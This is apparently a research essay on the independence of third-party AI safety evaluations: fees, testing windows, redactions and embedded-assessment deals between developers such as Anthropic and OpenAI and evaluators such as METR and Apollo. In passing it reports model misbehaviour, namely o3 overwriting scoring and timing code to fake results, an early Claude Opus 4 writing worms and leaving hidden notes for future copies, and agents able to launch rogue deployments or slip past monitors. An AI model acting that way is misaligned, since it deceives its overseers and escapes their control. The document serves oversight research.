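These experiments are good evidence that the way an assessor is hired, paid and checked can change its reports. But none of them tested how having only a few clients affects an assessor. In Gujarat, the researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditor, but did not compare auditors with few clients to auditors with many. The laboratory experiments did not vary how much of the assessor's income came from one client.

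The Gujarat auditors had a much larger market than AI evaluators do. There were hundreds of plants, and one audit team could take on as many as 15 a year. Many auditors could probably have survived losing one plant as a client, but false reports were still common. The reporting model predicts this when most clients want mild reports.

Concentration could still make the problem worse. To test this, an experimenter could let every client choose and pay its assessor, then randomly give some assessors one large client and others eight small ones worth the same in total. If the assessors with one client gave milder reports on the same evidence, concentration would be the cause.

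None of the participants in these experiments were AI evaluators, but a similar test with real vendors seems feasible. Researchers could hide known flaws in an open-weight model and pay several vendors the same fee to examine it. They could tell half the vendors that the model's developer will choose who gets the next contract, and the other half that an independent panel will. They could then count how many of the flaws each vendor found and how many it reported.

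## How often commissioned evaluations have published bad news

Outside evaluators have published a good deal of bad news about the developers they work with. One advised against releasing a model, and another wrote that a developer's safety argument was far from adequate. But the public doesn't know how many findings stayed private, so it can't tell how often evaluators or developers withhold bad news.

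METR's *Updates* page offers a partial answer for one evaluator. It lists ten pieces of work from October 2025 to early November 2026 on a particular developer's models or safety practices, seven at Anthropic and three at OpenAI. At least five contain an adverse finding. In two exercises METR found holes in internal monitoring, and in three reviews it disputed part of an Anthropic risk report. METR takes no fees from developers, so the rate could be different for vendors that do.

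### Four levels of severity

Adverse findings differ in how awkward they are for the developer. It helps to sort them into four levels:

1. Measured capability: a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, or that it does something undesirable at a measured rate.
2. Failed safeguard: testers get past a protection that the developer relies on.
3. Disputed developer claim: the evaluator disagrees with something the developer has stated about safety, or finds that the evidence doesn't support it.
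4. Advice against release: the evaluator tells the developer not to deploy the model.

The levels rank findings by how much they conflict with the developer, not by how dangerous they are. A finding that a model is skilled in virology is level 1 and criticism of a badly designed staff survey is level 3, even though the virology skill may matter far more to the public. Developers who commission capability tests expect to learn about capabilities. Findings at levels 3 and 4 are better evidence of an evaluator's freedom to speak, because they come when the developer has already taken a public position or is preparing a launch.

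### Cheating models and leaky monitors

In 2025, METR tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release and caught it reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is scored. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming task in which o3 replaced the scoring program with one that always returned a perfect score, then submitted a trivial solution. The Decoder reported another case, in which o3 overwrote the timing functions so that its program appeared extremely fast.

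METR found the behaviour in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, and The Decoder reported a rate of 1–2% of test cases for the whole three-week evaluation. This is a level 1 finding, and OpenAI released the model. METR published the details itself, probably after OpenAI's usual review.

METR's pilot study of four developers in early 2026 reached a more worrying conclusion. METR judged that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could make one highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR tried not to invite safety comparisons between them, and each company can more easily accept bad news that covers all four.

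The level 2 findings come from METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's agent monitoring and a similar exercise at OpenAI. In the OpenAI exercise, published in October 2026, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the October findings described the system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected production. METR had not verified the patches.

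The public learned about OpenAI's flaws three months late. The delay is defensible, since an earlier report could have helped someone exploit them. But the delay also makes it fairly easy for a developer to disclose a failed safeguard, because the company can announce the repair along with the problem.

### Disputes over Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in its published risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it asks METR to review the reports. This gives METR an unusual opportunity to disagree with a developer in public.

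Bad news can also disappear during the review process for good reasons. When METR (2025) reviewed the first of these reports, it asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. If Anthropic corrects a weak claim and METR then deletes its criticism, the evaluation has worked, but anyone counting published criticisms won't see that. For the March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined two versions of Anthropic's report and described how its two reviews differed. It also promised a new review if the final public text changed in ways that affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a developer could get a favourable review of one version and publish another.

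The reviews became more critical during 2026. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

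The October review concerned misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent some of the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training than the report did, and called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

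That is a level 3 finding even though METR and Anthropic agreed about the risk. If the models are safe mostly because they are not capable enough to do great harm, this becomes less reassuring with each more capable generation.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. After hearing Anthropic's feedback, METR made minor changes to the wording and improved part of its methodology, but it did not alter any conclusion. This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate public criticism, but weaker evidence that METR wrote everything it would have written if Anthropic had no veto. Some of the evidence behind the review was also not published. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public risk report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

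### What Anthropic redacted in November

On November 5, METR published two more documents about Anthropic. In the shorter one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research.

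Much of this dispute was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was significant but less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in private. The unpublished version of its report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said a figure above two was plausible. METR used numbers from the unpublished version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

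Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but it omitted how close the company was to the limit. Readers learned this because METR had read both versions.

The longer document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came from eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

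Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the removed evidence as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

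METR's agreement gave it some protection by allowing it to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The main result still reached the general press the same day, in an Associated Press story that Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

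The redactions mostly made the result harder for outsiders to check. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. A sceptic could reasonably believe from these figures alone that Anthropic had sped up only a little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR has a stronger case than the one Anthropic allowed it to print. This seems likely, since METR said the redacted evidence informed its conclusions most. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full disclosure might not have settled the argument.

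Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is credible, because a competitor could learn a lot from data on which research methods work. But the same data can be both commercially valuable and embarrassing, and only someone who has seen a redacted passage can judge which better explains its removal.

While the assessment was under way, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic did not suppress a finding, but the public won't learn what the check would have found.

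The fast progress counts as bad news because it cast doubt on what Anthropic had told the public about its own threshold, though some investors may welcome the progress itself. On November 10, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing alone doesn't show that METR's work caused the announcement.

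### Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4

The one clear level 4 finding here comes from Apollo Research, which charges for its work. In 2025, Anthropic contracted with Apollo to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) quotes Apollo's notes, which describe the model trying to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo recommended against releasing that version publicly or within Anthropic.

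The public learned of this advice from Anthropic, which included it in the model's system card (Fortune, 2025). The company published the harshest judgment of its model even though it controlled the document.

Anthropic wrote there that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen. It blamed them mostly on a known flaw that it had not yet dealt with when Apollo ran its tests: the early version was far too willing to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before a conversation begins. Anthropic later released the finished model under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, which has stricter protections than those it applied to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

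Apollo's advice was less damaging to Anthropic than it sounds, because a developer loses little by publishing a warning about a version it already meant to change, and the disclosure makes the company look open. The advice would have tested Anthropic's tolerance for bad news much more if it had concerned the final version a week before launch.

The early version's flaw may also have hidden others. If a model schemes whenever its instructions encourage it to, testers find plenty of scheming but learn less about whether it would scheme for subtler reasons. Apollo's published findings don't cover the finished model, so they can't show how much of the problem remained.

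| Evaluation | Level | Where the finding appeared | Fee | Developer's control over the text | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | 4 | System card | Under contract, amount undisclosed | Wrote the system card | Changed the model and released it with stricter protections |
| o3, 2025 | 1 | Evaluator's own report | None | General right to review and approve | Released the model |
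| OpenAI's agent monitoring, 2026 | 2 | Evaluator's own report | None to METR | Undisclosed | Reported patching the flaws that affected production |
| Anthropic's case on misalignment, October 2026 | 3 | Evaluator's own review | None | Could veto or redact | Used neither right |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | 3 | Evaluator's own report | None, but free model use | Could redact non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence, later said it had met its threshold |

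### Where paid vendors' findings go

Other paid vendors publish too. OpenAI says Irregular published its own assessment of GPT-5 after the usual review, so paid vendors aren't always limited to a sentence or two in a system card. But an assessment of a model's hacking skills is normally a level 1 exercise, and it reveals little about whether the vendor would contradict its client.

Public reports are an even poorer guide to red-teaming companies such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs. Clients such as OpenAI, which also uses the results to build new evaluations, pay these companies to find attacks that work. A vendor has good reason to report such attacks privately, since finding none might suggest that it hadn't tried very hard. The developer can then fix the weaknesses without anyone publishing them, so even excellent testing might add nothing to a count of adverse reports.

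Even when a vendor's work appears in public, the developer decides how much room to give it. Anthropic (2025) is a risk report of about 70 pages, and Apollo's evaluation takes up less than one of them, based on the contents list, which shows it starting on the same page as the next appendix.

### Why nobody can calculate a suppression rate

A researcher cannot calculate a suppression rate, the share of adverse findings that never reach the public, without knowing what the unpublished evaluations found.

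Suppose the public can read 20 commissioned evaluations, eight of which contain bad news, and that another 20 stayed private. The same 20 public reports are compatible with very different histories:

| Private evaluations with bad news | All adverse findings | Suppression rate | Share of all 40 evaluations with bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0% | 20% |
| 12 | 20 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 28 | 71% | 70% |

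In every row, 40% of the published reports contain bad news. In the first row, this overstates how often evaluators find problems, perhaps because they published the interesting results and not the dull ones. In the other two rows, it understates it. METR's five out of ten also covers only what METR published, so the share of everything METR found could be higher or lower.

Outsiders usually don't know the number of private evaluations either. Developers could narrow the range by disclosing that number, without revealing any results. With 20 public evaluations and four private ones, at most four of 12 adverse findings (33%) could be missing.

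Even that limit holds only if the published reports are complete. If three of the 12 favourable ones had each lost an adverse finding during the developer's review, and all four private evaluations contained bad news, seven of 15 adverse findings (47%) would be missing.

METR's pilot in early 2026 had several of these gaps, which METR openly acknowledged. Any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote its private reports before that point, so a company could have read its own report and then withdrawn. Four companies are known to have taken part, but the public would not have heard about a fifth that dropped out. METR also mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the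 main assessment.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced some of its decisions about what to leave out, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is often just good editing, and outsiders cannot count the claims an evaluator decided not to write down.

Sometimes the system card that would have reported a finding is also missing. Fortune reported that in the months before Claude Opus 4 came out, critics had complained that Google and OpenAI were publishing system cards late or not at all. If an evaluator's only public outlet is the system card, its findings stay unpublished until the developer releases one.

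### Who can afford to be blunt

These cases show that an evaluator can do commissioned work and still criticise the client in public. Anthropic published advice against releasing its own model and let through a severe review that it could have vetoed.

All the level 3 findings come from METR, which takes no fees and has other funding. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments, enough to cover more than eight years at its 2024 rate of spending, though it now plans much more ambitious work. If only an evaluator with that kind of backing can risk disputing a developer's claims, METR's reports are weak evidence of what a vendor that depends on fees would publish.

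Apollo is the obvious counterexample, since it worked under contract and went further than METR did. But one piece of advice about an unfinished model is weak evidence. Apollo was also still a nonprofit at the time and had not yet taken venture investment.

Even without fees, METR relies on the developers for access and free computing in its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because the company can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. During the November assessment, a METR team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review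 that person's work.

These ties should make METR milder, yet it published the November report and complained in it about the redactions, knowing that it could lose access later as a result. So either the pressure is weaker than Gyges believes, or METR would have been even harsher without it, and the published reports are consistent with both explanations.

METR's most critical reviews may be unusually strict because they appeared after the Hugging Face break-in, when AI companies were under intense scrutiny. American audits were also unusually strict just after Enron.

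METR is hard to compare with paid vendors mainly because developers ask them to do different jobs. Anthropic gave METR a written safety argument to review, so METR had a claim to dispute. An evaluator that receives only a model can measure what the model does, but has no such argument to assess. Taxpayer-funded evaluators can be limited in the same way. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, tested OpenAI's o1, they measured only its capabilities in specific areas and called the results partial and preliminary. Their report stayed at level 1 even though neither institute depended on OpenAI's fees. To find out whether fees make evaluators more cautious, a researcher would need a case where a paid vendor reviewed the same kind of risk report that METR reviews.

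## How developers set testing time, model versions and scope before release

A developer can limit what an evaluator finds by controlling testing time, model versions and access, even if it never edits the report. Between 2025 and the summer of 2026, evaluators became able to examine some models more closely but got little extra time to test them.

### Days of access

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asks developers to report the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to a model before its release. In 2025, OpenAI reported more than two and up to three weeks for GPT-5, and Google reported more than three and up to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI, which did not name its evaluators, reported more than five weeks for Grok 4.

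In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI gave the same answer for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5, and Google's answer for Gemini 3.1 Pro had dropped to that level. Anthropic and Meta gave no figure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI did not return the survey.

These are the longest windows, so other evaluators may have had much less time. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-5.5 for eight days. That figure and most of those below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, for which miclchen used Claude to collect testing times from system cards and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked them.

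| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
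| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

All of these periods are shorter than the 20 working days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The list covers only tests whose length somebody disclosed, so these periods may not be typical.

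In 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check a forthcoming OpenAI model. OpenAI denied compromising on safety, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. METR said it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time", according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. But METR had at least twice as long with o3 as with o1-preview or GPT-4.5.

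The case that testing time has declined is stronger over a longer period, although some testers gained time. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and red-teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch. But those experts tried successive versions during development, while METR runs a fixed set of tests near the end.

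### What a short test can miss

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, and the runs are independent of each other. The chance that an evaluator never sees it in *n* runs is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance of missing the failure = 0.999ⁿ

If a model fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average, testers have about a 61% chance of missing the failure in 500 runs and about a 5% chance in 3,000. If customers ran the model a million times, it would fail about 1,000 times.

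If the evaluator can complete 250 runs a day, 500 runs take two days and 3,000 take 12. A three-day test would have a 47% chance of missing the failure, and a 20-day test less than 1%. Raising the daily limit would help as much as adding days. OpenAI, Google and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute that their evaluators could send more queries than ordinary customers but still had a limit.

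An evaluator that sees no failures in 500 runs can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in 167. It could truthfully report "We found no dangerous behaviour" about many models that fail far too often.

Real tests are usually less informative than this calculation suggests. Runs of the same task tend to resemble each other, so repeating 30 tasks 100 times each reveals less than trying 3,000 different ones. The evaluator also has to notice the failure. When METR tested an automated monitor on artificial examples of a model planning to underperform, the monitor caught 79% of them. At that detection rate, the chance of missing the failure in 3,000 runs rises from 5% to 9%.

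Evaluators also need time to design tests, which matters more than extra runs when a model behaves in a new way. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems. They rarely have time to invent a method, adapt an old one or repeat a test that went wrong. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it received its first checkpoint 12 days before the release and expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

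### Which version the evaluator tests

An evaluation of an early checkpoint applies to the released model only if later training changed nothing important. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the release, so it did not test the final model before customers could use it.

Testing several versions of a model leaves less time to test the final one. METR published a log of its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI said the second checkpoint was final. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. Apart from some work on the early checkpoint, the published results all date from after the bug warning, so METR had much less than two weeks to collect them.

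Even developers don't always release exactly what they tested. Google told the institute that it made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests and did not mention them in the model card. Anthropic and Meta said they had released the version they tested. The entry for OpenAI repeats Google's answer, including the references to Gemini, so it isn't evidence about GPT-5.5. These answers concern the developers' own last round of tests, and an outside evaluator may have tested an older version.

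Some test results are more likely than others to still apply after a small change to the model. A little extra training is unlikely to remove a model's knowledge of virology, but it could change which requests the model refuses.

### Safeguards and hidden reasoning

Developers can help evaluators tell a refusal from a lack of skill by switching off the filters around a model. They can go further and provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. For their 2026 models, OpenAI and Meta reported giving at least one evaluator a helpful-only version or something equivalent. Google reported only switching off filters, so its model could still have refused requests.

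None of the three reported the two deepest kinds of access in the survey. One lets evaluators retrain the model without restrictions, and the other lets them read or change its internal workings. Both can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss.

Access to the model's written reasoning can change how an evaluator interprets a good result. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a test in which high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, which suggests it was not underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control condition. An evaluator that saw only the answers would have reported the high scores but missed the signs of suspicion.

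An evaluator's access to a model's reasoning can come with a condition. METR could see GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning only through a connection without zero data retention, the setting that stops a developer from keeping an evaluator's questions and the model's replies. A developer that keeps this data could learn how the tests work, and its next model might then do well on them without being any safer. OpenAI says it offers zero data retention on request where technically feasible, and Google says it doesn't log evaluators' tests.

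Access improved considerably at OpenAI. METR and Apollo have been able to read its models' reasoning since GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits this access with helping to show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and with exposing many cases of cheating. In June 2026, METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, a guide to getting the best performance from the model, and answers to questions about OpenAI's internal practices (METR, 2026). OpenAI also kept testing its safeguards during the model's preview period, according to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*.

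More access did not guarantee a clear answer. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's tests that METR considered none of its own estimates of the model's abilities robust. This was partly due to a weakness in the tests, which OpenAI could not have fixed just by sharing more with METR.

### Questions outside the test

A narrow test can produce an accurate result that tells the reader very little. The UK institute found that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) improved its performance in simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the larger budget. A report that the model had failed with 10 million tokens would be accurate, but an attacker who paid for more tokens might still succeed.

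Evaluators leave out some questions themselves. METR chose not to assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's alignment, its usefulness for biological weapons or the general risk that it would sabotage OpenAI's work. The access METR could expect influenced this choice, because METR thought a convincing study of sabotage might require much deeper collaboration with the developer. METR also did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly. OpenAI attributed this to METR's limited capacity and its work with OpenAI on a broader pilot.

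The timing of a test can also limit which questions it helps answer. OpenAI told the institute that outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many of its own teams were using the model. The evaluators' results could inform the public release but came too late to help OpenAI decide whether to let its staff use the model. That earlier decision may matter more for a model that might sabotage research or escape its developer's control.

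### Two views of adequate access

Developers argue for limits on outside testing in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They want to choose the timing and depth of each test according to the model's risks and intended use and the assessor's qualifications. A model far from any danger threshold may need only a check of the developer's own results, while one close to a threshold might benefit from independent tests as well. The Forum also recommends giving assessors the minimum information they need and requiring them to show they can protect it. Thorough testing also takes staff time and computing power.

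The Forum also has a good argument for testing late. It considers open-ended tests most valuable on a model that is about to be released or already on sale, because an earlier version may have quirks that customers will never see. Charnock and colleagues partly agree, noting that a model may change a lot during a 20-day test, so a longer window can mean testing the wrong version. A developer could avoid this by sharing an early checkpoint for evaluators to build their tests on, then giving them enough time to repeat the tests on the final version.

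Charnock and colleagues also want access to depend on risk. For a minor update, they would accept ordinary questioning of the model and basic information about it. For a large jump in ability, they would add options such as retraining the model and seeing the probability of each word it might produce. They would reserve full access to its internal workings for the most consequential cases, or for when technology can protect the developer's secrets. The main disagreement is therefore over who decides how risky a model is. Under the Forum's approach, the developer decides, and it also bears the cost of a delay.

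OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) mainly covers what evaluators should report. Under its recommendations, evaluators would state which claim they tested, which model version, tools and budget they used, and how they checked for cheating, refusals and faulty tasks. If performance was still improving when the budget ran out, they would call the result a lower bound. Following this advice would make a developer's restrictions much easier to see. But the playbook does not commit OpenAI to a minimum testing window, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still get only three days to test.

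OpenAI also asks evaluators who test its models' abilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own software for coding agents. This is a reasonable minimum but would be a poor substitute for the evaluator's own setup. In METR's preliminary comparison, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much worse with Codex than with METR's software.

METR wants deeper access to developers' internal systems than ordinary pre-release tests provide. It warned in its GPT-5.6 report that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from monitoring, and that checking for this requires such access. The embedded assessments that began later in 2026 were partly a response to this problem.

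### Haste, secrecy or bargaining power

Short testing windows have innocent explanations. Developers race to release models, and Anthropic described the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as done on "fairly short notice". Security is also a real concern, since word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator that works for several developers could inadvertently pass on what it learns. Both sides are also short of staff, because the developer's engineers have to support the evaluator, and the evaluator may have several models to test at once.

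These explanations are compatible with bargaining power. Competition to release models explains why a developer wants the test to end in a week, but the evaluator can't make the developer wait, because the developer can usually release the model anyway.

Evaluators that developers don't pay can also get short testing windows. The taxpayer-funded UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and METR, which takes no fees, had a week with GPT-4.5. Both depend on developers for early access, as paid vendors do, so fees may not be the main source of developers' power over evaluators.

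Google and xAI reported longer testing windows in 2025, so three weeks is not a technical limit. Google's shorter window in 2026 is weak evidence of a tougher attitude, because Google regards Gemini 3.1 Pro as an update to Gemini 3 Pro rather than a new flagship, and a smaller change may need less testing.

### How to tell whether dependent vendors get worse terms

Nobody has shown that a vendor that depends on a developer's fees accepts worse testing terms than an independent evaluator. A fair comparison would need two evaluators doing similar work on the same model, because the number of testing days alone is weak evidence. An automated quiz may need only two days, while a study of deception may need two months.

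Researchers would also need to know what each evaluator asked for and which offers it refused. Suppose a developer offers every evaluator one week of testing. An independent evaluator turns down two of four offers and negotiates three weeks for each of the others, while a dependent vendor accepts one week all four times. System cards would show an average of three weeks for the independent evaluator and one week for the vendor. They would show the same averages if the developer had offered the independent evaluator three weeks without any bargaining because its tests take longer.

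Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 is a small piece of evidence that commercial vendors don't always accept the terms developers set. But Apollo works for several developers and had other funding, so a vendor with one large client might have decided differently.

Changes in a vendor's finances would be a better test. If a vendor gained a large new source of income and then won longer testing windows or deeper access, while the developer's terms for other evaluators did not change, the vendor's earlier financial dependence would be a likely explanation for the tighter limits it had before.

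An evaluator could also measure the effect of these restrictions by repeating a rushed pre-release test without a deadline once the model is on sale, and counting what it had missed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several tests that METR ran on released models without the developers' involvement, including models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. An evaluator would still need the developer's permission to retest helpful-only versions or models that stay inside the company.

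## The terms of the embedded assessments agreed in autumn 2026

An embedded assessment lets outsiders see how a developer trains and uses its models, so the two sides have much more to negotiate than they would for a few days of testing a finished model. Anthropic and OpenAI announced agreements with several evaluators between September and November 2026, and Reuters reported on some of the talks behind them. Together, the announcements and reporting are the most detailed public evidence of how developers and evaluators bargain.

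### From promises to agreements

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. As a precedent, Amodei cited bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors inside banks. But Anthropic can choose its evaluators and send them away, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

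Amodei also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

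The first agreement was with Accenture, a large consultancy. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on September 18 that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead red-teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard tests. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, or about $200 million a year. Even if only a tenth of Anthropic's investment went to Accenture, Accenture would receive about $20 million a year, more than twice what METR spent in 2024.

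Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It therefore agrees with its critics that a developer should not fund its own evaluator. However, nobody had set up a pool for it to pay into. Later that month, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposed a body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

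In private negotiations, both companies offered less generous terms than they had promised. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The measures discussed included having the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work and stopping evaluators from working at two developers at once. Both companies still wanted strict control on October 5, according to Stan, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand.

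Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

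Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The METR team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

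METR probably had an unusually strong bargaining position. A developer can usually do without an outside test, but Amodei had promised this one publicly and had named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. If METR had withdrawn over publication rights, Anthropic would have had to explain why. METR also had plenty of money from other sources. A new firm that needs the contract has neither advantage, and Anthropic's account suggests that new firms get worse publication terms. But Anthropic may just trust METR more after a year of working together, so the difference in terms isn't proof of bargaining power.

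OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. It presented them as a way to meet its commitments under the White House's voluntary accord on AI and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fell short of that pledge.

### The agreements clause by clause

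The two agreements with the most detailed public terms are METR's with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI.

| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no fees but uses free model access | Apollo generally asks for fair market value |
| Who sets the questions | METR chooses its methods and decides its findings | The agreement sets four claims for Apollo to assess |
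| Duration | Anthropic promised ongoing access | Four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, plus conversations with researchers |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact any non-public information | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
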